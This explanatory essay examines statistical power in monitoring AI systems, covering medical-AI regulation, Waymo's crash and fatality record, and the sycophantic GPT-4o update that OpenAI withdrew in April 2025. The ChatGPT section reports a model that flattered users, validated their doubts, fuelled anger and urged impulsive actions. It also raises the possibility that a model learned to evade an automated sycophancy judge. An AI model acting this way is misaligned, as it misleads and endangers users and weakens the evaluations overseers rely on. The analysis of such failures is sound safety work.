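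Article 72 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, to have a monitoring plan and to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. Manufacturers can build this into the monitoring they already do for medical devices, and they will continue to report injuries mainly under the older medical device regulation. The Act as adopted applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028. On either timetable, the duties are not yet in force in December 2026.

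In the United States, manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and about malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but individual doctors don't have to. In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, including monitoring their performance. Sebin and Karaman Sebin still cited it as a draft in September 2026, and such guidance is only a recommendation, even when final. Rules for medical devices also don't cover every tool that influences care; Kenya's regulator, for example, decided that the language model in the clinics fell outside its remit.

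The AI Act and the FDA's reporting rules both give manufacturers the main responsibility for monitoring, but hospitals hold most of the diagnoses that would reveal an error. Neither sets a minimum statistical power for detecting a decline in a tool's performance. With 50 confirmed cases from hospitals in a year, a manufacturer would have about a 21% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85%.

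## Driverless cars, injury crashes and deaths

Car crashes are hard to overlook, unlike a tumour missed by hospital software, which the hospital may never learn about. American regulators require companies to report crashes involving their driverless cars. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, also publishes the number of miles its cars drive. By June 2026 they had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. That is enough to show that they have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on similar streets, but deaths are so much rarer that it is not yet clear whether the cars prevent them.

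### How many miles are enough

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was no more dangerous than human drivers. In 2013 there were 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. If a fleet runs the same risk on every mile, the distance n that leaves a 5% chance of seeing no deaths is

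n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

This is the rule of three applied to miles. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover the distance. A fleet with half the human death rate would still have a 78% chance of failing the test, because at least one death would occur over that distance.

Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers takes much longer. If λ₀ is the human death rate per mile and λ₁ is the fleet's, the distance needed for 80% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level is

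n = λ₁ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁)]²

A fleet with a death rate 20% below the human rate would need to drive 11 billion miles to detect the difference. Driving 5 billion miles would give only 50% power. If the death rate were 5% lower, the fleet would need to drive 215 billion miles.

Multiplying n by λ₁ gives the number of events the fleet would have over that distance. For a 20% improvement, it is about 99 for any type of event. Americans had 77 reported traffic injuries per 100 million miles, 71 times the death rate, so showing a 20% improvement takes 161 million miles for injuries, compared with 11 billion for deaths.

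A large improvement can be detected from far fewer events than a small one, but detecting it still takes longer when the outcome is rarer. Waymo's cars had driven 8.6 million miles in the Atlanta area by June 2026. Human drivers would have had about 56 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo had seven, a difference that chance cannot explain. Human drivers would also have had about two crashes causing serious injury or death. Waymo had none, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 15% chance of the same result.

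### Waymo's record on injuries

Waymo compares its number of crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The 95% intervals in the table are calculated from the counts, assuming the human rate is exact.

| Outcome | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
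| Airbag deployed | 437 | 80 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reached a similar result by another method. It covered Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, up to the end of 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a relative risk of 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40). For crashes known to have caused a non-fatal injury, the relative risk was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32). In seven Waymo crashes, nobody knew whether anyone was hurt. If all seven caused injuries and none of the unclear human crashes did, Waymo would still have had about 72% fewer injury crashes.

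Deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report is subjective, and the mileage figures in the IIHS study had to come from Waymo. But either problem seems unlikely to produce a difference this large.

### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has too few miles for a significant result, but the IIHS data allow a rough one. Human drivers in Waymo's areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than RAND's partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. At this rate, human drivers would have been involved in fatal crashes about six times over 271 million miles.

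Waymo's cars were in at least two fatal crashes. Hastings and Hastings' *Waymo (AV) Accident Statistics* describes a high-speed crash involving several vehicles in San Francisco in January 2025. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025) reports that in September a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was turning right, and another driver then ran over the rider and fled. Waymo's count of three crashes with serious injury or worse includes fatal ones, so at most three were fatal, unless police reports are missing for others. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a further death after the June cut-off, when a car in Dallas knocked a man into a Waymo in the opposite lane.

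Two fatal crashes where six were expected give a relative risk of 0.33, with an interval from 0.04 to 1.2. Waymo may therefore prevent nearly all fatal crashes, or it may have slightly more than human drivers. The upper limit would narrowly meet the 1.3 margin that the FDA once set for diabetes drugs, but a third fatal crash would raise the limit to nearly 1.5.

The estimate of six expected fatal crashes is also uncertain. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo mostly drives on slow streets, where crashes are less likely to kill, human drivers might have had only three or four fatal crashes there. Waymo's two fatal crashes would then be weak evidence of any improvement.

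If Waymo's true rate of fatal crashes is half the human rate, it will need about 880 million miles of driving for 80% power to detect the improvement. Waymo reported driving 4 million miles a week (CleanTechnica, *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update*, 2026), and at that pace it would reach that total in about three more years.

### From injuries to deaths

Researchers could avoid the wait by assuming that deaths fall by the same proportion as injuries. Two fatal crashes are about four times as probable if Waymo prevents 82% of fatal crashes as if it prevents none. Two are less consistent with the 95% reduction in serious crashes, which would give only about a 4% chance of two or more fatal crashes.

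But injury crashes are a surrogate endpoint, and Waymo's cars have a different mix of them than human drivers do. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the 404 expected of human drivers. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, only 48% fewer than the 169 expected. Front-to-rear crashes therefore make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but about a sixth of human drivers'. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often, a difference that was not quite significant. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

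The reduction in deaths could be larger or smaller than the reduction in injuries. Kalra and Paddock note that alcohol is a factor in 41% of fatal crashes and distraction in 10%. Driverless cars remove these risks from their own driving, but a drunk or distracted driver can still hit them. Waymo simulated its software in reconstructions of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. The result is encouraging, but reconstructions of human crashes cannot reveal deaths from mistakes that only driverless cars make.

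### Choosing the human drivers

Any comparison of this kind depends on the background rate, here the crash rate of human drivers. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo estimate this rate from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the places where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways. They give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, because busy districts have more crashes per mile.

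Waymo also adjusts the human rate for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them never reach police records, while Waymo has to report even minor injuries. It divides the recorded human rate by 0.68. Without this correction, the estimate for human drivers would be about 696 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that deploy airbags or cause serious injuries, so it understates its advantage if police records miss some of those crashes.

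The choice of area can affect the human benchmark more than the correction for unreported crashes does. For San Francisco, Waymo estimates a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) estimate 1.27. Without the correction, Waymo's figure is still about 4.6. Much of the remaining gap probably arises because the IIHS team averaged over the whole urban area, including quieter suburbs. The IIHS team also counted fewer Waymo crashes, so the estimated reductions in injury crashes relative to human drivers are closer than the human rates, at 90% in Waymo's analysis and 76% in the IIHS analysis. For police-reportable crashes of every severity in San Francisco, however, the IIHS team found a reduction of only 35%.

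Researchers must also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo's miles include only its own cars, so comparing its rate with the crash rate of 1.9 would make a fleet that drove exactly like humans look about 75% more dangerous than human drivers.

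The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is the right comparison for judging whether replacing human drivers would reduce injuries, but not for judging whether Waymo drives as well as a careful person. The second question is harder to answer because nobody records how many miles careful people drive. A study of insurance claims covering 25 million miles came closer to answering it by comparing Waymo with recent models of human-driven cars. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those cars, and 92% fewer than all human-driven cars.

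Waymo's injury rate is also lower partly because some of its cars are empty when they crash. In 31 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, nobody was in the Waymo. People benefit if empty cars replace occupied ones, but not if they add to traffic. However, airbags can deploy in an empty car, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injuries, which suggests that empty cars explain only part of the advantage.

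### Why all miles are not alike

Waymo pools the miles driven by every version of its software, which increases statistical power. The newest versions account for a large share of the total because the fleet has grown quickly. Teoh and colleagues also note that studies of earlier versions found crash rates 55% and 64% below those of human drivers, so the cars have not obviously become worse.

But, as with hospital software, results from old versions may not apply to a new one. Suppose an update doubled the rate of injury crashes. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would need about three and a half weeks of driving to have 80% power to detect the change. If the update doubled only the rate of crashes with serious injuries, detecting it would take about four years. Waymo would have changed the software again by then, and its combined results since 2020 would still look excellent in the meantime.

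New kinds of road raise the same problem. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that Waymo had opened freeways to its cars in five areas, including Phoenix and Los Angeles. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. Its record on city streets is a poor substitute because cars travel faster on freeways, pedestrians are rare, and stopping can itself be dangerous.

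### Failures that cause no crash

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymos had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries at the construction site, and paused freeway driving in its other markets too. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that safety problems had already halted its freeway rides in California once before in 2026.

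A driverless car that enters a construction zone without hitting anyone isn't included in a count of injury crashes, although the next car to do so might kill a worker. There is also no published rate of human drivers entering construction zones to compare against. Even without that comparison, the department acted because Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones after the company had tried to correct the problem.

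The three cars in the closure also illustrate a weakness in the mileage calculations, which assume that crashes are independent. Human drivers mostly make mistakes separately, but cars with the same software can all make the same mistake on the same day. A fault that appears only in unusual conditions could cause many crashes at once after hundreds of millions of uneventful miles.

Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker* describes a software recall in December 2025 after Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses. Such a pass usually harms no one, but sometimes a child is crossing in front of the bus. If one illegal pass in 10,000 injured a child, monitors who counted passes would have 10,000 times as many events as those who counted injured children. But they would have to know in advance that passes were worth counting.

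A failure can also make an ordinary crash worse. In 2023 a car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise then ended its driverless service. The incident would count as a single injury crash in a comparison of crash rates.

### Whether to wait for proof

Regulators cannot demand proof of how driverless cars affect deaths before the cars go into use, because the cars have to drive hundreds of millions of miles to provide it. But regulators can decide how quickly fleets grow in the meantime. Waymo estimates that its cars prevent about 13 injury crashes a week. At that rate, holding the fleet at its present size for three years when it could have doubled would result in about 2,000 more injury crashes. It would also result in about 11 more fatal crashes, if Waymo reduces those as much as injury crashes. Waymo cites another RAND modelling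 study, which found that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

Others argue that nobody should assume those lives would be saved. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) argues that the evidence doesn't yet settle the question and that there are better ways to prevent fatal crashes. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that Waymo's cars have driven only on urban roads mapped in advance. A large reduction in injuries also does not guarantee a similar reduction in deaths.

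On the city streets where Waymo operates, the case for waiting is weak. Even if its rate of fatal crashes is 20% above the human rate, that means about one extra fatal crash in 271 million miles, compared with 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or death. The case for waiting is much stronger on freeways, in places with snow, and for companies with less experience. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot programmes with scheduled safety reviews so regulators can change the rules as evidence accumulates.

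Those reviews would need better data than regulators now collect. Companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo had published mileage complete enough for the IIHS study. Teoh and colleagues want every company to report its miles by month and location. David Harkey, the institute's president, says in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

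## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 and the limits of product experiments

After a software update, Waymo needs weeks of driving to learn whether injury crashes have doubled. OpenAI can compare two versions of ChatGPT much faster because hundreds of millions of people use it every week. It runs a randomised trial, called an A/B test, in which it gives some users the new version, leaves others on the old one, and compares how the two groups behave.

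In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update had done well in an A/B test, but it flattered users and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

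### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by having them write answers, scoring the answers with a set of reward signals, and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, engineers added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. They also made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

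OpenAI then tested the combined model. Offline tests, which score a model's answers to prepared questions, covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results were mostly good. Safety tests focused on malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. In the A/B test, OpenAI looked at users' ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers, and how they used ChatGPT. The small group who tried the new version seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a *New York Times* investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that they were also more likely to come back every day.

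Experienced staff also talked to the model before its release, and some thought it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says that these staff did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a somewhat different account. They said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and set up a channel to discuss sycophancy.

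None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and its rival Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI had to weigh good test results against a few testers' unease, and it released the update.

The A/B result deserved less weight than it got, because it would have been evidence against sycophancy only if sycophantic models usually do worse with users. The engineers had trained this model partly on users' approval, so a sycophantic version could be expected to do well. The testers' unease was better evidence of whether the model was sycophantic, even though nobody could quantify it.

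The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday 28 April. The restoration took about a day.

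Users exposed this fault quickly because it was common, immediate and easy to recognise. They are less likely to report a harm that affects their own judgement. Early signs of this kind of harm looked like praise. In March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was shedding light on the mysteries of the universe.

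The March version that OpenAI restored had problems too. Altman wrote that the "last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the March version was one of them. An A/B test measures only the difference between two versions, so it cannot reveal a fault that both share.

### Too few users, or no measurement

An experiment can miss a harm because it has too few observations or because nobody measures the harm. Adding users helps only in the first case.

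Suppose 1 in 10,000 users of the old version suffers severe distress during a test, and the new version doubles the risk. By the formula used for drug trials, the test needs about 235,000 users per arm to have 80% power to detect this increase. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the two arms would include about 0.1% of them. A company with 50,000 users could not run the test. OpenAI would probably also miss the harm if it tested only 20,000 users per arm. It should then expect four cases on the new version and two on the old, and an exact test would have about 5% power.

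A larger test exposes more people to a possible harm. In this example, the new version would cause distress to about 24 of the 235,000 people who used it in the test. But releasing it to all 500 million users without detecting the problem would harm about 50,000.

Sycophancy was a much easier harm to detect because it was common. Suppose the share of excessively flattering answers rose from 5% to 10%. Reviewers could detect the increase by scoring about 430 answers from each version, each from a different user. Even a small A/B test could supply that many answers, but nobody was scoring them for flattery. Testing a hundred times as many users would have given OpenAI a more precise measure of how much people liked the update, without showing how often it misled them.

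### Guardrail metrics

Technology companies try to catch side effects with guardrail metrics, measures that should not get worse while the main measure improves. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how the music service Spotify uses them. If a change is meant to make people listen to more music, for example, Spotify might check that they don't listen to fewer podcasts and that the app doesn't crash for more users. Spotify rolls back 42% of its experiments because of guardrail metrics, according to Schultzberg's *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics*.

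A company can test a guardrail metric in two ways. With an inferiority test, it releases the change unless it finds evidence that the metric has become worse. With a non-inferiority test, it releases the change only if it finds evidence that the metric has not become worse by more than a safety margin, like the margins the FDA set for diabetes drugs.

The choice of test can reverse the decision. Suppose a chatbot company tries an update on 5,000 users while another 5,000 keep the old version. Sixty users of the update receive a harmful answer, compared with 50 of the others. The difference is not significant, so the update passes an inferiority test. But the 95% confidence interval for the change in the share of users who receive a harmful answer runs from a decrease of 0.2 percentage points to an increase of 0.6. If the safety margin is 0.2 points, the update fails a non-inferiority test,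 because the interval includes increases larger than the margin.

An update that raised the true rate from 1% to 1.2% would have about an 84% chance of passing the inferiority test, but only a 2.5% chance of passing the non-inferiority test. The non-inferiority test also blocks harmless updates when the experiment is too small. With 5,000 users per arm, a harmless update would pass only about 17% of the time, and the company would need about 39,000 per arm to raise that to 80%. A company therefore has a reason to run large experiments if it uses non-inferiority tests, but not if it uses inferiority tests, and Schultzberg notes that adding inferiority tests does not change the planned sample size. Spotify's teams often start with inferiority tests because they are simpler, but almost all switch to non-inferiority tests within a year.

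Requiring an update to pass every guardrail reduces its chance of release. If ten guardrails are independent and a harmless update has an 80% chance of passing each one, it has a 0.8¹⁰ chance of passing them all, or about 11%. Schultzberg and colleagues correct for this by raising the power of each test. If β is the acceptable chance of rejecting a good update and G is the number of guardrails, each test needs

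power = 1 − β / (G + 1)

The extra 1 is for the success metrics, at least one of which must improve. The chance that an update fails at least one test is at most the sum of its chances of failing each test. Here those chances add up to β, so a good update passes every test with probability at least 1 − β, even if the metrics are related. For ten guardrails and a β of 20%, each test needs 98.2% power, which takes a little over twice as many users as 80% power.

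The significance level for guardrails needs no such correction. Each additional test in an ordinary search for harms adds another chance of a false alarm, but the significance level in a non-inferiority test controls the risk of passing a harmful update. An update must pass every guardrail, so adding guardrails does not increase that risk.

Spotify's rule also blocks a change if any metric is significantly worse, even when the decline is within the margin. A very large experiment might rule out a 1% fall in podcast listening but find clear evidence of a 0.5% fall. The non-inferiority test alone would allow that change.

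Schultzberg thinks a margin is useful mainly because choosing one makes people state how much of one thing they would give up for another. This is easier to state for podcast minutes than for the number of users whom a chatbot encourages to harm themselves, and a company may not want to publish a margin for such harm. But a company that refuses to choose a margin still accepts some risk, and the size of its experiment determines how much. No margin would have stopped the April update, though, because sycophancy was not among the metrics.

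### Harms that take months

In its first account of the update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Some people come to depend on a chatbot over weeks or months. A two-week test cannot detect dependence that takes two months to develop, however many users it includes, just as a drug trial that ends too soon misses harms that appear later. The early stages may even look like a success in the test, because a user who is becoming dependent comes back every day.

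OpenAI has said that it pays attention to whether people return to ChatGPT because returning shows that the product is useful. That is often true, but the return rate also rises when people cannot stop using it. In October 2025, after some users complained that a newer, safer model was colder, the head of ChatGPT circulated a goal to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company with such a goal needs a separate measure of dependence to tell whether an increase came from usefulness or from people being unable to stop.

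Longer studies can help. In autumn 2024, researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use ChatGPT daily. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. People who are already lonely or distressed may turn to a chatbot more often, so heavy use may not have been the cause. A study of this size can detect modest changes in average loneliness but, like most drug trials, has little power to detect rare harms.

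A company could also keep a random group of users on an old version for six months and compare them with everyone else. But OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT, or about one every ten weeks, so the comparison would measure the combined effect of several updates. It could still show whether the updates as a whole were making people more dependent, though users on the old version would go without improvements during the test.

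### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and planned to offer some updates to volunteers first. Volunteers may notice harms that nobody thought to measure, but they are not a random sample of users, and a small group is unlikely to include anyone who suffers a rare harm.

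By August 2025 OpenAI was measuring sycophancy offline and in A/B tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052 on an offline sycophancy test, where lower is better, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI had also used sycophancy scores as a reward signal in training. If the same automated judge scored the training answers and the tests, the model may have learned partly to avoid the kinds of flattery the judge recognises.

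In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that standard release tests would also cover emotional reliance and mental health emergencies such as psychosis and mania. These harms are harder to define than a heart attack. Clinicians who rated the same answers agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, and such random disagreement tends to hide real differences between models.

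The next month, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported A/B test measurements of these harms. OpenAI warned that the results had "wide error bars" because undesirable answers were rare and the tests were relatively small. GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on emotional reliance than the version it replaced, both in offline tests and in the A/B test. The A/B result had low statistical confidence, but two results in the same direction are stronger evidence than either alone. OpenAI released the model, which still did better than the August version, and said it was investigating further.

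OpenAI had begun to measure some of the harms it had previously overlooked, but it did not always have enough data to rule out an increase. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) calls the model "comparable" to its predecessor wherever the difference is not statistically significant. One such category is hateful content, where the share of unsafe answers to deliberately difficult prompts rose from 9.6% to 17.3%. A rise that large would normally be significant with several hundred prompts, so the test set was probably small. The word "comparable" is misleading here because the result does not rule out a substantial decline in safety.

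OpenAI has also released models that did worse in offline tests, after finding no increase in harm in live tests. It did so in March 2026, when its *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reported worse offline results on self-harm. *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes a clearer case from August. In simulated long conversations, 9.9% of answers from GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules on self-harm, compared with 3.3% for the model it replaced, a statistically significant increase. OpenAI "did not observe an increase" in undesirable answers about self-harm among real users, and it released the model and promised further monitoring.

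The disagreement has reasonable explanations. The simulated users are adversarial, and ordinary conversations are rarely so difficult. The new model also did better on the simulated conversations than the May version, which had broken the rules in 14.8% of its answers. But how reassuring the results from real users are depends on how many took part. If 1 in 10,000 users received an undesirable answer about self-harm from the old model and the new one tripled that rate, a test with about 78,000 users per arm would have 80% power to detect the increase, while a test with 20,000 per arm would have about 17%. OpenAI published neither the number of users nor a safety margin, so outsiders cannot tell how large an increase the test could have missed.

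## Estimating rare harms among chatbot users

OpenAI has to identify harmed users before it can learn whether a new version of ChatGPT harms more people than the last one. In October 2025 it published estimates of how many users show signs of serious distress. The numbers are large, but they don't show whether ChatGPT caused the distress. Researchers have looked for harm in randomised trials, hospital records, news reports and users' complaints, but none has so far given a reliable estimate of the excess risk.

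### How many users are in distress

OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) or mania (an abnormally elevated and overactive state). About 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the rates have not changed, about 700,000 people a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 1.5 million show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

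OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of these conversations, asked mental health experts to review the definitions, and estimated how often the conversations occur in ordinary use. It warned that the estimates could change materially as its methods improved, and that later figures might not be comparable. It does not seem to have published new estimates since. OpenAI also developed MentalHealthBench with more than 80 mental health experts, but this test measures how well models respond in realistic conversations, not how many users are in distress.

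The weekly rates also don't show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly figure is still 0.15% if the same people show signs of suicidal intent every week, but more than 7% if they are different people each week.

Some people who don't use chatbots become psychotic or suicidal, and some people turn to ChatGPT because they are already in distress. To calculate an excess risk, researchers would need the background rate among similar people who don't use ChatGPT. OpenAI can't measure that rate from conversations, as it can for users, because non-users have no ChatGPT conversations. An A/B test can't measure it either, because both groups use ChatGPT.

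### Searching with an imperfect classifier

Suppose a harm affects 1 in 10,000 users. OpenAI searches for it with a classifier, software that sorts conversations into categories. The classifier flags 90% of the affected users but also 0.1% of everyone else. Among a million users, 100 are affected, and the classifier flags 90 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the other 999,900, so only about 8% of the flagged users are affected.

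If a new version of the chatbot doubles the rate of harm, the share of users flagged rises only from 0.109% to 0.118%, because most flags are false alarms unrelated to the change. An A/B test would need about 2.2 million users per arm for 80% power to detect this increase, compared with 235,000 if the classifier made no mistakes.

Even a test of that size could mislead if the two versions produce different numbers of false alarms. For example, the new version might be better at fiction, so more people might use it to write stories about characters with delusions. If that raised the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.109%, the number of flagged users would rise as much as if the harm had doubled.

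Human reviewers could remove many of the false alarms. If they judged every flagged user correctly, the test would need about 260,000 users per arm, and the reviewers would read the conversations of only about 600 people. In practice they would make mistakes, since even OpenAI's clinicians often disagreed about the same answers. Reviewing flags from all users would also be a far bigger job than reviewing those from a test, because at these rates the classifier would flag about 1.1 million people in a billion. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review.

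OpenAI could instead make the classifier stricter. If it missed half the true cases but flagged only 0.01% of other users, the test would need about 1.1 million users per arm, half as many as before. OpenAI explains that it tolerates some false alarms to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations. That makes sense when the classifier is used to help people, because a missed user may be about to attempt suicide. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) describes a reported failure of this kind. But when the classifier is used to compare two versions of a model, avoiding false alarms can matter more than finding every case.

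The same errors could distort OpenAI's estimates, which it published without error rates. Suppose its 0.07% estimate for psychosis or mania is simply the share of users its software flagged. If the software detected 90% of true cases and wrongly flagged 0.05% of other users, the true share would be about 0.02%. If it missed half the cases and raised no false alarms, the true share would be 0.14%. OpenAI may have corrected for such errors, but outsiders can't check.

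### Trials of therapy chatbots

Randomised trials can separate the effect of a chatbot from the distress that leads people to use one. In March 2025 researchers at Dartmouth College published the first clinical trial of a therapy chatbot based on generative AI, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025) tested the chatbot, Therabot, on 210 adults who had depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 people access to it, with daily prompts for the first four weeks, and put 104 on a waiting list.

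At both four and eight weeks, symptoms had fallen significantly more with Therabot than on the waiting list in all three diagnostic groups. Among Therabot users with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 51%. Some of the advantage may have come simply from receiving attention, and Heinz and colleagues recommend that future trials compare the chatbot with another treatment instead.

The investigators estimated the trial's power by simulation, according to The Mental Elf, a website that reviews mental health research. A simpler calculation gives a rough estimate. If the participants were split evenly among the three diagnoses, each comparison would have about 35 people per arm and about 92% power to detect a difference of 0.8 standard deviations in a symptom score, conventionally considered a large effect.

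The power to detect a serious harm is far lower, even with all three groups combined. Suppose 1% of people on the waiting list attempted suicide within eight weeks and the chatbot doubled that risk. The investigators should then expect about two attempts among Therabot's users and one on the waiting list. An exact test would have less than 1% power, and reaching 80% would take about 2,300 people per arm. If the chatbot caused psychosis in 1 in 1,000 users, the chance of seeing at least one case among the 106 Therabot users would be only 10%. Even if there were no cases, the risk could still be as high as 2.8%, by the rule of three.

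Staff intervened 15 times because of safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and corrected inappropriate responses from Therabot 13 times. The interventions don't show that Therabot made anyone suicidal, because people on the waiting list had no chatbot in which to express such thoughts. The corrections are a more useful measure of the software. Users sent an average of 260 messages each, so staff made roughly one correction for every 2,000 messages. But the trial's results apply to a chatbot with staff ready to step in, and most people who use ChatGPT don't have that protection.

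Researchers could also gain power by measuring the changes that come before a crisis. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that risk develops over time, and describes a minority of users who drift over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis. It also lists less obvious harms, such as lost sleep and social withdrawal. A trial of a few hundred people could measure everyone's sleep each week but might not include a single case of psychosis. Lost sleep is still a surrogate endpoint, so researchers would have to show that it predicts psychosis or suicide attempts in chatbot users.

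### What hospital records show

Psychiatric records cover many more people than these trials, including patients too ill to take part in one. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a Danish study that searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Chatbot use seemed to have worsened the illness of 38 patients, or 7 per 10,000. Most of the harm involved delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. The researchers also found patients who used chatbots in ways that may have helped, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

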